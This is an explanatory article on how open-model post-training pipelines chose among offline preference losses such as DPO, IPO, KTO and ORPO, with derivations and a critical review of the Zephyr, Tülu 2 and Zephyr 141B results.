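# How open-model post-training pipelines chose among offline preference objectives

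## What is an offline preference objective?

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a series of further training stages on smaller and more carefully chosen data. One of these stages, preference tuning, uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer (the chosen one) and a worse answer (the rejected one). An offline preference objective is a loss function, the quantity that training reduces, for learning from a fixed set of these pairs. The model generates no new answers during offline training. In online training, the current model generates answers throughout, and a reward model or a program scores them.

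The best-known offline objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Dozens of variants followed within two years, most with reported gains over DPO, and developers of open models have had to choose among them.

### From base model to assistant

Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of a full pipeline because its developers released the data, code and checkpoint from every stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) start from a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Training on about 939,000 prompts with answers produces an SFT checkpoint that can hold a conversation.

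Preference tuning starts from that SFT checkpoint and, for the 8-billion-parameter version, uses about 271,000 preference pairs. One copy of the checkpoint is trained, while another stays frozen as the reference model against which DPO measures every change.

The resulting DPO checkpoint then goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This stage uses about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or instructions to write a certain number of paragraphs. It needs no example answers. The model writes an answer, the program gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise, and an online algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts the model.

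Each stage therefore needs different data. SFT needs an answer worth imitating, preference tuning needs only a comparison between answers, and RLVR needs a checker, which exists for arithmetic but not for most conversation.

Not every pipeline has all of these stages. Hugging Face's Zephyr stops after DPO (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). The more recent Olmo 3 runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order as Tülu 3, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Earlier work mostly treated preference tuning as a way to match human tastes, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) presents it as a way to gain capabilities that SFT alone does not provide.

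### Making a preference pair

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so most open pipelines get theirs from other language models. The template is the dataset introduced in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023). *UltraFeedback* took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected answers to each from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included different sizes of the same model family so that a family's style would not always coincide with good or bad quality.

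GPT-4 then received the prompt with all four answers at once. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score.

To turn these scores into pairs for Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's scores, took the answer with the highest mean as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. If the four means are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0, the first answer is chosen and any of the others may be rejected. They picked at random rather than always taking the worst answer to keep the pairs varied and make the task harder. The pairs don't record the gap between the scores, so plain DPO treats 4.5 against 4.0 exactly like 4.5 against 2.0.

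Lambert and colleagues updated the recipe for Tülu 3 with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge. They also added answers from their own SFT checkpoint, which makes part of the dataset on-policy. Training on this data is still offline because the checkpoint generated all its answers before preference tuning began. A judge is not strictly necessary. For part of the Olmo 3 data, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

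### How DPO removes the reward model

Before DPO, learning from preferences usually took two steps. Developers trained a separate reward model on the pairs, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with a high reward. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of that second step. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the frozen reference model, x for a prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the reward. The aim is to maximise the average over prompts, and over the model's own answers to them, of the reward minus a penalty:

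average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text that the reward model scores unreliably, or give only a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution, the optimal policy π⋆ ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model as a producer of answers):

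π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. As a recipe this is nearly useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

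The reward of an answer now equals a measure of how much the optimal policy has raised or lowered that answer's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

One more ingredient is necessary, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at σ(difference between their rewards), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the awkward term β · log Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Only the probabilities of the two language models remain. Putting the model in training in the place of π⋆, and fitting it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

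loss = −log σ(β · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]), where h(y) = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The quantity h is the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive if the model now assigns the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The loss contains no reward model, and computing it doesn't require generating new text. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code.

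For example, suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, about 0.693, so the model has made some progress on this pair. The gradient weights each pair by how badly the model still orders it. This pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38, so the next update will depend more on other pairs.

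Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, since their gap is also 5. Lambert points out that the loss can therefore improve while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

If β in this example were 0.5 instead of 0.1, a gap of 1 would produce the same margin of 0.5 that a gap of 5 did. So the higher β is, the less the model moves away from the reference to fit the pairs.

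### What the variants change

Later objectives mostly change the reference model, the treatment of length or the shape of the loss, and several change more than one. Some, such as ORPO and SimPO, drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation but means the loss no longer explicitly ties the model to the SFT checkpoint.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can build up a large log-ratio from small changes per token. Human and model judges also tend to favour long answers. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO therefore divide by the number of tokens.

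The DPO loss flattens as the gap between the two answers' scores grows but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little. IPO aims for a fixed gap instead. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, and APO-zero pushes each answer up or down relative to the reference model without looking at the gap between them. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a loss compares two answers or treats each separately affected results more than the particular score it assigns to an answer.

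### What the tests measure

Claims that one objective beats another rest on benchmarks. Some of these are chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges open-ended answers. MT-Bench has two-turn conversations in eight subject areas, and GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and measures how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's. Its second version corrects for answer length. Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark. GPT-4 both labelled the UltraFeedback pairs and graded these early chat benchmarks, so a higher score after training on UltraFeedback may partly reflect a better match to GPT-4's preferences.

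Tests of specific skills usually rely on an answer key or a checking program. The Tülu 3 evaluation suite covers most of the skills that matter for comparing objectives, and it separates the tests its developers used to guide their work from those they held out until the end.

| Skill | Tests used in development | Tests kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
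| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Code | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Exact instruction following | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
| Chat and general instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

IFEval tests exact instruction following by checking constraints that a program can verify, such as a word count, but not the quality of the answer. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Some also measure how often it complies with harmless requests that look dangerous, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The Tülu 3 suite has no multilingual category, although the training data include prompts from Aya, a multilingual dataset.

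Whether a gain on any of these tests will carry over depends on how the test relates to the training data and to the developers' decisions. A test is in-domain if its tasks resemble those in the training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. It is held-out if the developers did not use it when choosing data, loss or settings. A held-out test can still be in-domain. DeepMind Mathematics was held-out for Tülu 3, but it is in-domain by subject because mathematics was a large part of the training data. IFEval was neither held-out nor out-of-domain, because the developers consulted its scores and generated training prompts from its list of 25 constraint types. They intended IFEval-OOD, which has 52 other constraints, to be both held-out and out-of-domain.

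Whether objectives appear to differ can depend on how closely the test matches the training data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used five methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K training set. The methods' scores spanned 19.3 percentage points on the GSM8K test but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their averages on three general reasoning tests spanned 0.47 points.

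### Comparing two losses fairly

Developers usually justify a choice of loss with an ablation, in which they retrain the model with one component removed or replaced, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. Tunstall and colleagues did this for the stages of Zephyr. They trained the base model with DPO alone, with SFT alone, with SFT followed by DPO, and with SFT followed by more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers. The last run serves as a control because it shows the model the good answers without the comparisons, so a difference between it and the SFT-then-DPO run cannot come merely from having seen better text.

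To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data or longer training, an ablation needs the same starting checkpoint, the same pairs and the same number of passes over them. It also needs equal tuning, and published comparisons often fall short on this. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, kept DPO fixed and varied only β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating scale that converts into win rates. The whole gain from DPO over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint. A new loss with carefully chosen settings can therefore easily outscore DPO with poor ones, even if the loss itself is no better.

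Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets, so reusing settings from an earlier project does not solve the problem. Validation loss, measured on pairs set aside from training, is not a reliable guide either. On chat benchmarks, the run with the lowest validation loss landed, on average, 62% of the way from the best run to the worst. One reason for caution comes from *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), where two runs with different values of β, and learning rates adjusted to match, produced almost indistinguishable loss curves but models at substantially different distances from the reference model.

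The best learning rate also depends on the test. In the same 4-billion-parameter experiments, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best combined results on the chat benchmarks, while a rate five times as high worked best on the tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Tuning every loss on chat alone therefore does not show which loss is best for mathematics.

A fair comparison searches for the best settings for each loss separately, with a similar budget, because β has a different scale in different losses. Zephyr used a β of 0.1 with plain DPO, whereas Tülu 3 used 5 with a version that divides the log-ratios by length. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates per method. With this tuning, they found that the other objectives performed about as well as DPO or worse.

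Li compared DPO with 19 other objectives on identical data and code, and none was significantly better than DPO. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO, but Li set its β to 0.1, while the Tülu 3 developers had tried 2 and 10. The deficit may therefore be due as much to the setting as to the loss. With the same β and 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat DPO, 85.8% to 83.9%. The finding that no variant clearly wins is more convincing than any single method's rank.

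Finally, a comparison needs repeated runs because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Developers control this randomness with a number called the random seed. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of their 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds and changed nothing else, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. If preference tuning varies nearly as much, a single run that puts one loss a point ahead of another is weak evidence. Testing many variants makes lucky results more likely, so Li ran each of the 20 objectives with five seeds and required a stricter level of significance. ORPO's average lead of 4.1 points over DPO was not significant at that level.

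Repeated runs can be misleading if the software doesn't use the random seed it is given. Li found that a bug in how the training code passed the seed to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had made supposedly independent runs identical. After the bug was fixed, the standard deviation between DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model was about two points.

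## Why did Zephyr and Tülu 2 adopt DPO?

When Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, developers of open models were struggling to reproduce the older method, which required a reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls that most open models their developers called "aligned" had only gone through SFT. DPO promised a way around the difficulty, but developers took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the learning rate had to be surprisingly low. Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face released in October, was the first DPO model to attract wide attention. In November, the Allen Institute for AI applied almost the same recipe to Tülu 2 and scaled it to 70 billion parameters.

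### The Zephyr recipe

Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They first trained on the whole collection, but the resulting model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked about cleaning a car. They then corrected the capitalisation, filtered out unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

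DPO then used the 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with a β of 0.1, batches of 32 pairs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* that many practitioners would have started from about 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher. The final model was trained for one epoch (a full pass over the data) of SFT and three of DPO. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

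Tunstall and colleagues said they chose DPO because it needed no human annotation, did not have to sample answers during training, and was cheap. Avoiding human annotation was an advantage of UltraFeedback rather than DPO, since a PPO pipeline could have trained its reward model on the same GPT-4 scores. DPO itself removed the need for a reward model and for repeatedly generating answers. Obtaining a reward model general enough for PPO was a serious obstacle at the time, and Lambert estimated that the data for one would cost on the order of millions of dollars.

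Zephyr performed impressively for what it cost to train. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench and won 92.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

### Four ways of training Mistral 7B

To find out how much DPO contributed, Tunstall and colleagues ran the four-way ablation described earlier, with one epoch per stage.

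| Training after the base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

DPO alone failed largely because the model did not learn the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In one example, the DPO-only model answered a riddle about overtaking a runner in the same words as the model trained with both SFT and DPO, but then kept writing the template's markers, one empty turn after another. SFT teaches the format directly because the model imitates complete, correctly formatted conversations. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, which contains little information about the format when both answers follow it.

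Adding DPO to SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 points and the AlpacaEval score by only 0.42 percentage points. Tunstall and colleagues describe the improvement as large on both benchmarks, but each AlpacaEval score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Only the final model, trained with DPO for three epochs, showed a clear gain on AlpacaEval, and the ablation has no SFT control trained for that long.

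To control for exposure to better text, the ablation included a second round of SFT on the preferred answers, which made the model worse. This is the most useful result in the ablation, although the control wasn't perfectly matched. The SFT runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the DPO rate, and a lower rate in the second round might have done less damage. Tunstall and colleagues also report only one score for each of the four recipes, with no repeats under different random seeds.

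### Overfitting and the choice of three epochs

After one epoch of DPO, Zephyr ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, a strong sign of overfitting, yet Tunstall and colleagues got their best MT-Bench score after three epochs. However, longer DPO training lowered the score if the SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch. The scores in their search over training lengths ranged only from about 7.0 to 7.3, and Lambert wrote that variations of this size are often within the noise.

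The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the page that accompanies the released model, includes a training log. In that log, the loss on pairs set aside from training reached its lowest point, 0.496, about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. By the end it had risen to 0.75, above DPO's starting value of 0.693, so the finished model had a worse loss on those pairs than the SFT checkpoint. The finished model still ranked 78% of them correctly, compared with 80% when the loss was lowest, but it had become much more confident about the pairs it got wrong.

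The log also records the average log-ratio on the evaluation pairs, which ended at about −45 for chosen answers and −83 for rejected ones. So the model had learned to distinguish chosen from rejected answers, but it had made both far less probable than they were under the reference model.

Tunstall and colleagues concluded that the overfitting did no harm, but they checked this only on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which could miss a loss of knowledge or of skill in other languages. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives more reason for caution. It found that optimising the preference loss beyond a certain point consistently made answers worse, with DPO and two other offline losses, on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

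Tunstall and colleagues found Zephyr competitive with proprietary models in several MT-Bench categories but much worse in mathematics and coding, and its model card lists a score of only 12.7% on GSM8K. It is unclear whether DPO made the model better or worse at such tasks, because the paper does not compare it with the SFT checkpoint on mathematics or coding.

The same gap affects the claim that DPO improved academic performance. Zephyr beat the other 7-billion-parameter chat models on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, but most of those models had a different base, and the comparison again omits the SFT checkpoint. UltraFeedback also contains some questions from TruthfulQA, one of the four tests. In experiments on Mistral and Llama models, *FocalPO* (2025) found that MMLU and GSM8K scores fell after DPO, even though the average over six tests rose.

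### Tülu 2 and the first DPO model at 70 billion parameters

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Tülu 2 on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained each model for two epochs on 326,154 SFT examples, a mixture of human-written and model-generated data, and then applied DPO. They chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and they copied Zephyr's β, learning rate, batch size and three epochs of training on UltraFeedback.

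Ivison wrote in a blog post, *Camels in a changing climate* (2023), that the settings worked straight away at all three sizes. The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips and produced, to the developers' knowledge, the largest DPO model publicly released at the time. Lambert said it was the first time in his career that a first run had succeeded. PPO would have been much harder to fit on this hardware. In *Life after DPO* (2024), a lecture on the team's later PPO experiments, Lambert said that two 70-billion-parameter models barely fitted on a 512-core machine.

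One recipe worked on two model families and across a tenfold range of sizes, which was good evidence that DPO was practical but does not show that the settings were the best ones. Ivison and colleagues report no search over β or the learning rate, and Lambert admitted that they kept the third epoch at 70 billion parameters for "mostly vibes reasons". The AlpacaEval win rate had risen by about five points in the first epoch, four in the second and only marginally in the third.

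Unlike the Zephyr developers, Ivison and colleagues published scores for the SFT and DPO versions side by side on a broad set of tests. Each cell below gives the scores before and after DPO, in that order.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, % wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (chat, 1–10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
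| GSM8K (mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| HumanEval (code, ten attempts) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

### Gains in chat, little change elsewhere

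DPO raised Tülu 2's AlpacaEval score by 8.5 to 11.2 points, depending on model size. It raised the MT-Bench score at the two larger sizes but not at 7 billion parameters. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect length, because the GPT-4 judge tends to favour long answers, and DPO made Tülu 2's answers 15% longer at the smallest size and about 40% longer at the largest. Zephyr's answers were still nearly twice as long as Tülu 2's.

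Since GPT-4 was both labeller and judge, which could inflate these scores, Ivison also reported a result from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models on their own prompts. The largest Tülu 2 model was the best open model there, but its rating only matched that of a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, whereas AlpacaEval had put it level with GPT-4. The human votes confirm that Tülu 2 was a good chat model for its time, but suggest that AlpacaEval overstated its quality. They do not isolate the effect of DPO, which would require an Arena rating for the SFT version too.

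Outside chat, DPO's effects were mostly small. MMLU scores changed by at most half a point, and HumanEval scores improved noticeably only for the smallest model. GSM8K scores rose 3.5 points at 13 billion parameters and fell 1.5 at 70 billion, while BigBenchHard scores fell two to three points at the smallest and largest sizes. Ivison and colleagues published no repeated runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Their conclusion that DPO did not significantly change most capabilities seems fair.

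Even within MT-Bench, the gains did not extend to mathematics or code, where scores fell at all three model sizes, though sometimes only slightly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, mathematics dropped from 3.75 to 2.95 and coding from 4.30 to 3.60, while writing rose from 7.30 to 8.70. Each category has only ten two-turn questions, so any single figure is unreliable, but the declines were consistent across sizes.

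After DPO, Tülu 2's toxicity fell at every model size, most of all in the smallest. Zephyr was trained with the same loss and nearly the same settings, yet it produced toxic text on 64% of the same prompts. Its developers at Hugging Face had removed the "in-built alignment" of their datasets after finding that this raised the MT-Bench score, and they warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text. The safety of a model trained with this DPO recipe therefore depended on the rest of the pipeline.

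### The fall on TydiQA

The exception to the flat results was TydiQA, in which the model reads a passage and answers a question about it in one of several languages. DPO lowered the score by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13.5 points for the 13-billion model and 17.8 points for the 70-billion model. After DPO, the largest model did worse on this test than the smallest one.

At 70 billion parameters, the drop on TydiQA caused the average over the seven tests in the main comparison, which excludes MT-Bench, to fall from 73.8 to 72.1. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by about a point, entirely because of AlpacaEval.

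Ivison and colleagues attributed the fall to the training data. Both the SFT and DPO sets were mostly English, and neither deliberately included other languages, so DPO probably pushed the models further from those languages. SFT had already had a milder effect, lowering the largest base model's score from 62.6 to 53.6. They suggested adding multilingual data to both stages but did not test this.

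Answer length may also have contributed. TydiQA scores the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, so extra words can lower the score even if the answer is correct, and DPO had made the models wordier. It is unclear from the published results how much of the drop came from a loss of language ability and how much from a change in style, but they show that a large regression can accompany a large gain in chat scores. Zephyr's developers checked for regressions on four academic tests, none of which measured multilingual ability. Zephyr scored 23.7 on TydiQA in Ivison and colleagues' tests, but how much of that weakness came from DPO is unknown without a score for its SFT checkpoint.

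### No comparison with another loss

Zephyr and Tülu 2 compared DPO with SFT alone or with more SFT, but not with another preference loss on the same data. The results support adding a preference stage, but they don't show that DPO was a better choice for it than another loss.

The closest thing to a comparison of methods is Tunstall and colleagues' contrast between Zephyr and Xwin-LM, a family of chat models trained with PPO. The 7-billion-parameter Xwin-LM scored 6.19 on MT-Bench and 87.8% on AlpacaEval, below Zephyr on both. But it was built on Llama 2, a weaker base than Mistral 7B (Xwin-LM, 2023). Its developers had also used their own comparison data and had released neither a technical report nor their source code. Tunstall and colleagues tested the first version of Xwin-LM. In October, the month Zephyr came out, its developers announced a second version with better data and further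 PPO training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from about 48% to 60% (Xwin-LM, 2023).

Zephyr's own ablation suggests how little the contrast reveals about the two methods. Its SFT checkpoint scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, so Zephyr was ahead of Xwin-LM before DPO began. The Tülu 2 results point the same way, because Tülu 2 and Xwin-LM share the Llama 2 base:

| Model | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
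|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (Mistral) | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| Tülu 2 7B (Llama 2) | DPO | 6.27 | 85.1 |
| Xwin-LM 7B, first version (Llama 2) | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8 |
| Tülu 2 70B (Llama 2) | DPO | 7.89 | 95.1 |
| Xwin-LM 70B, first version (Llama 2) | PPO | 7.53 | 95.8 |

Among models built on the same base, the DPO models scored higher on MT-Bench and the PPO models scored higher on AlpacaEval. Even this comparison is not well controlled, since the SFT and preference data still differed, but it does not show the clear advantage that Zephyr seemed to have.

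Ivison and colleagues left a proper comparison with PPO to future work. They made that comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and on UltraFeedback, PPO averaged 1.2 points higher than DPO, according to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. Hugging Face later tested other offline losses. Soon after the release of Tülu 2, Lambert had predicted that developers would almost certainly add terms to the DPO loss as they learned what worked in practice.

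## What did Hugging Face find when it tested alternatives to DPO?

Hugging Face's tests of alternatives to DPO produced no consistent winner. The ranking in an early comparison changed from one model to another. The company's own models moved from DPO to ORPO in 2024, back to DPO for SmolLM2, and on to APO-zero for SmolLM3 in 2025, a choice that rests on experiments with a single 3-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face was in a good position to test alternatives because it maintains TRL, an open-source training library that offers many of them as options of a single DPO program. Changing the loss often takes one line of code. By August 2026, the library's *Paper Index* gave settings for about twenty papers that modify DPO.

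### IPO and pairs that look certain

Researchers at DeepMind proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in late 2023 to address overfitting in DPO. A preference dataset usually records one verdict per pair, so the data look as if the judge would prefer the chosen answer every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 100% corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. DPO can therefore keep lowering the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β.

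The cause is the scale on which DPO measures preferences, the logarithm of the odds that an answer wins. On that scale, moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning counts as much as moving from 50% to 91%. IPO works with the probability itself, where the first step is worth 0.9 points and the second 41. In the notation used earlier, with h for an answer's log-ratio, the loss for one pair becomes:

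loss = (h(chosen) − h(rejected) − 1/(2β))²

IPO sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, which is the gap in the earlier worked example. At that gap, the IPO loss is zero and would rise if the gap grew, whereas DPO would keep widening it. A higher β lowers the target and keeps the model closer to the reference.

The original evidence for IPO was slight. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* that the IPO paper contained experiments only on bandits, toy problems with a few possible actions and no text. In one experiment, with three options in a fixed order of preference, DPO pushed the best option's probability almost to 1 whatever the regularisation strength, while IPO's result varied with it. The paper's learning rate of 10⁻² was no guide to training a language model, since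 it was 20,000 times the rate that had worked for Zephyr-7B. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, replied with a one-page note that defended DPO and proposed changes to strengthen its regularisation.

### KTO and feedback on single answers

DPO also needs two answers to the same prompt, while much real feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from such labels. Its name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. KTO has one loss for good answers and another for bad ones:

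loss(good answer) = w₊ · [1 − σ(β · (h(y) − z₀))]

loss(bad answer) = w₋ · [1 − σ(β · (z₀ − h(y)))]

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss falls as the log-ratio of a good answer rises above z₀ or that of a bad answer falls below it. Developers can use the weights w₊ and w₋ to correct for having many more answers of one kind, or to treat bad answers as more important. Because σ flattens at both ends, answers whose log-ratios are already far from z₀ have little further influence.

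Developers can still use KTO on preference pairs by splitting each pair into one good and one bad answer. This discards the information that both answers belong to the same prompt and leaves KTO's main advantage unused.

### The January 2024 comparison

In January 2024, Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on Zephyr and on OpenHermes, another open chat model. It tried several values of β and scored the results on MT-Bench. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, reported in *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) that IPO did well on Zephyr but not on OpenHermes. Argilla judged the outcome inconclusive and called for more experiments on realistic tasks. That seems right, because small differences on MT-Bench are noisy.

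IPO at first looked weaker than it was because Hugging Face's code mistakenly summed the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them. In its *DPO Trainer* documentation, Hugging Face now specifies an average for IPO and a sum for DPO. It attributes the average to the IPO paper, though Grinsztajn and colleagues found that the paper did not discuss whether to sum or average.

The error changes the effect of a given β. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5 in both versions. In the summed version, two 500-token answers can reach it with an average difference of 0.01 per token, so the model hardly has to change. In the averaged version, the target is an average difference of 5 per token, which requires an enormous change.

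Grinsztajn and colleagues measured the effect on a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using a reward model to score the summaries. Averaging instead of summing raised the best β thirtyfold, from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO and from 0.1 to 3 for DPO. With β tuned separately, the summed and averaged versions reached similar final rewards. The main danger in summing on short summaries is therefore that a developer searches the wrong range of β and concludes that the loss is bad. Chat answers vary much more in length, so averaging may make a larger difference there.

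In the slides for a later talk, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching of Hugging Face recommend testing β from 0.01 to 1.0 and refer readers to the January comparison for more.

### ORPO and the 141-billion-parameter Zephyr

The next release tested a loss that removes the separate SFT stage, without which DPO had failed in Zephyr-7B's ablation. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss:

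loss = NLL(chosen) − λ · log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

The first part, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen answer, is the ordinary imitation loss of SFT, and the model learns the chat format from it. The second part compares the two answers. For each answer, p is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean), and the odds are p / (1 − p). If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25. Their ratio is 4, and the second part is the weight λ times −log 0.8, or about 0.22λ. Neither part uses a reference model.

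In 2024, Hugging Face used ORPO to train Zephyr 141B with Argilla and the Korean university group KAIST AI. The base model was Mixtral-8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model that Mistral had released only the day before the Zephyr announcement. About 35 billion of its 141 billion parameters are active for each token. Hugging Face said in the announcement that it chose ORPO because the method needs no SFT step and takes much less compute than DPO or PPO.

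The training data were 7,000 multi-turn preference pairs. Argilla had taken dialogues from the SFT dataset Capybara, added answers from newer models to the final turn, and had GPT-4 rank them. Three epochs took 1.3 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. Training was fast partly because of ORPO and partly because the dataset was about a ninth the size of the one used for Zephyr-7B.

Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 141B-A35B* gives the purpose of the model as testing how well ORPO works at scale, and compares it with two other chat models:

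| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | BigBenchHard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 141B (ORPO) | 8.17 | 65.06 | 58.96 | 44.16 |
| DBRX Instruct | 8.26 | 52.13 | 48.50 | 41.16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 8.30 | 55.08 | 45.31 | 47.68 |

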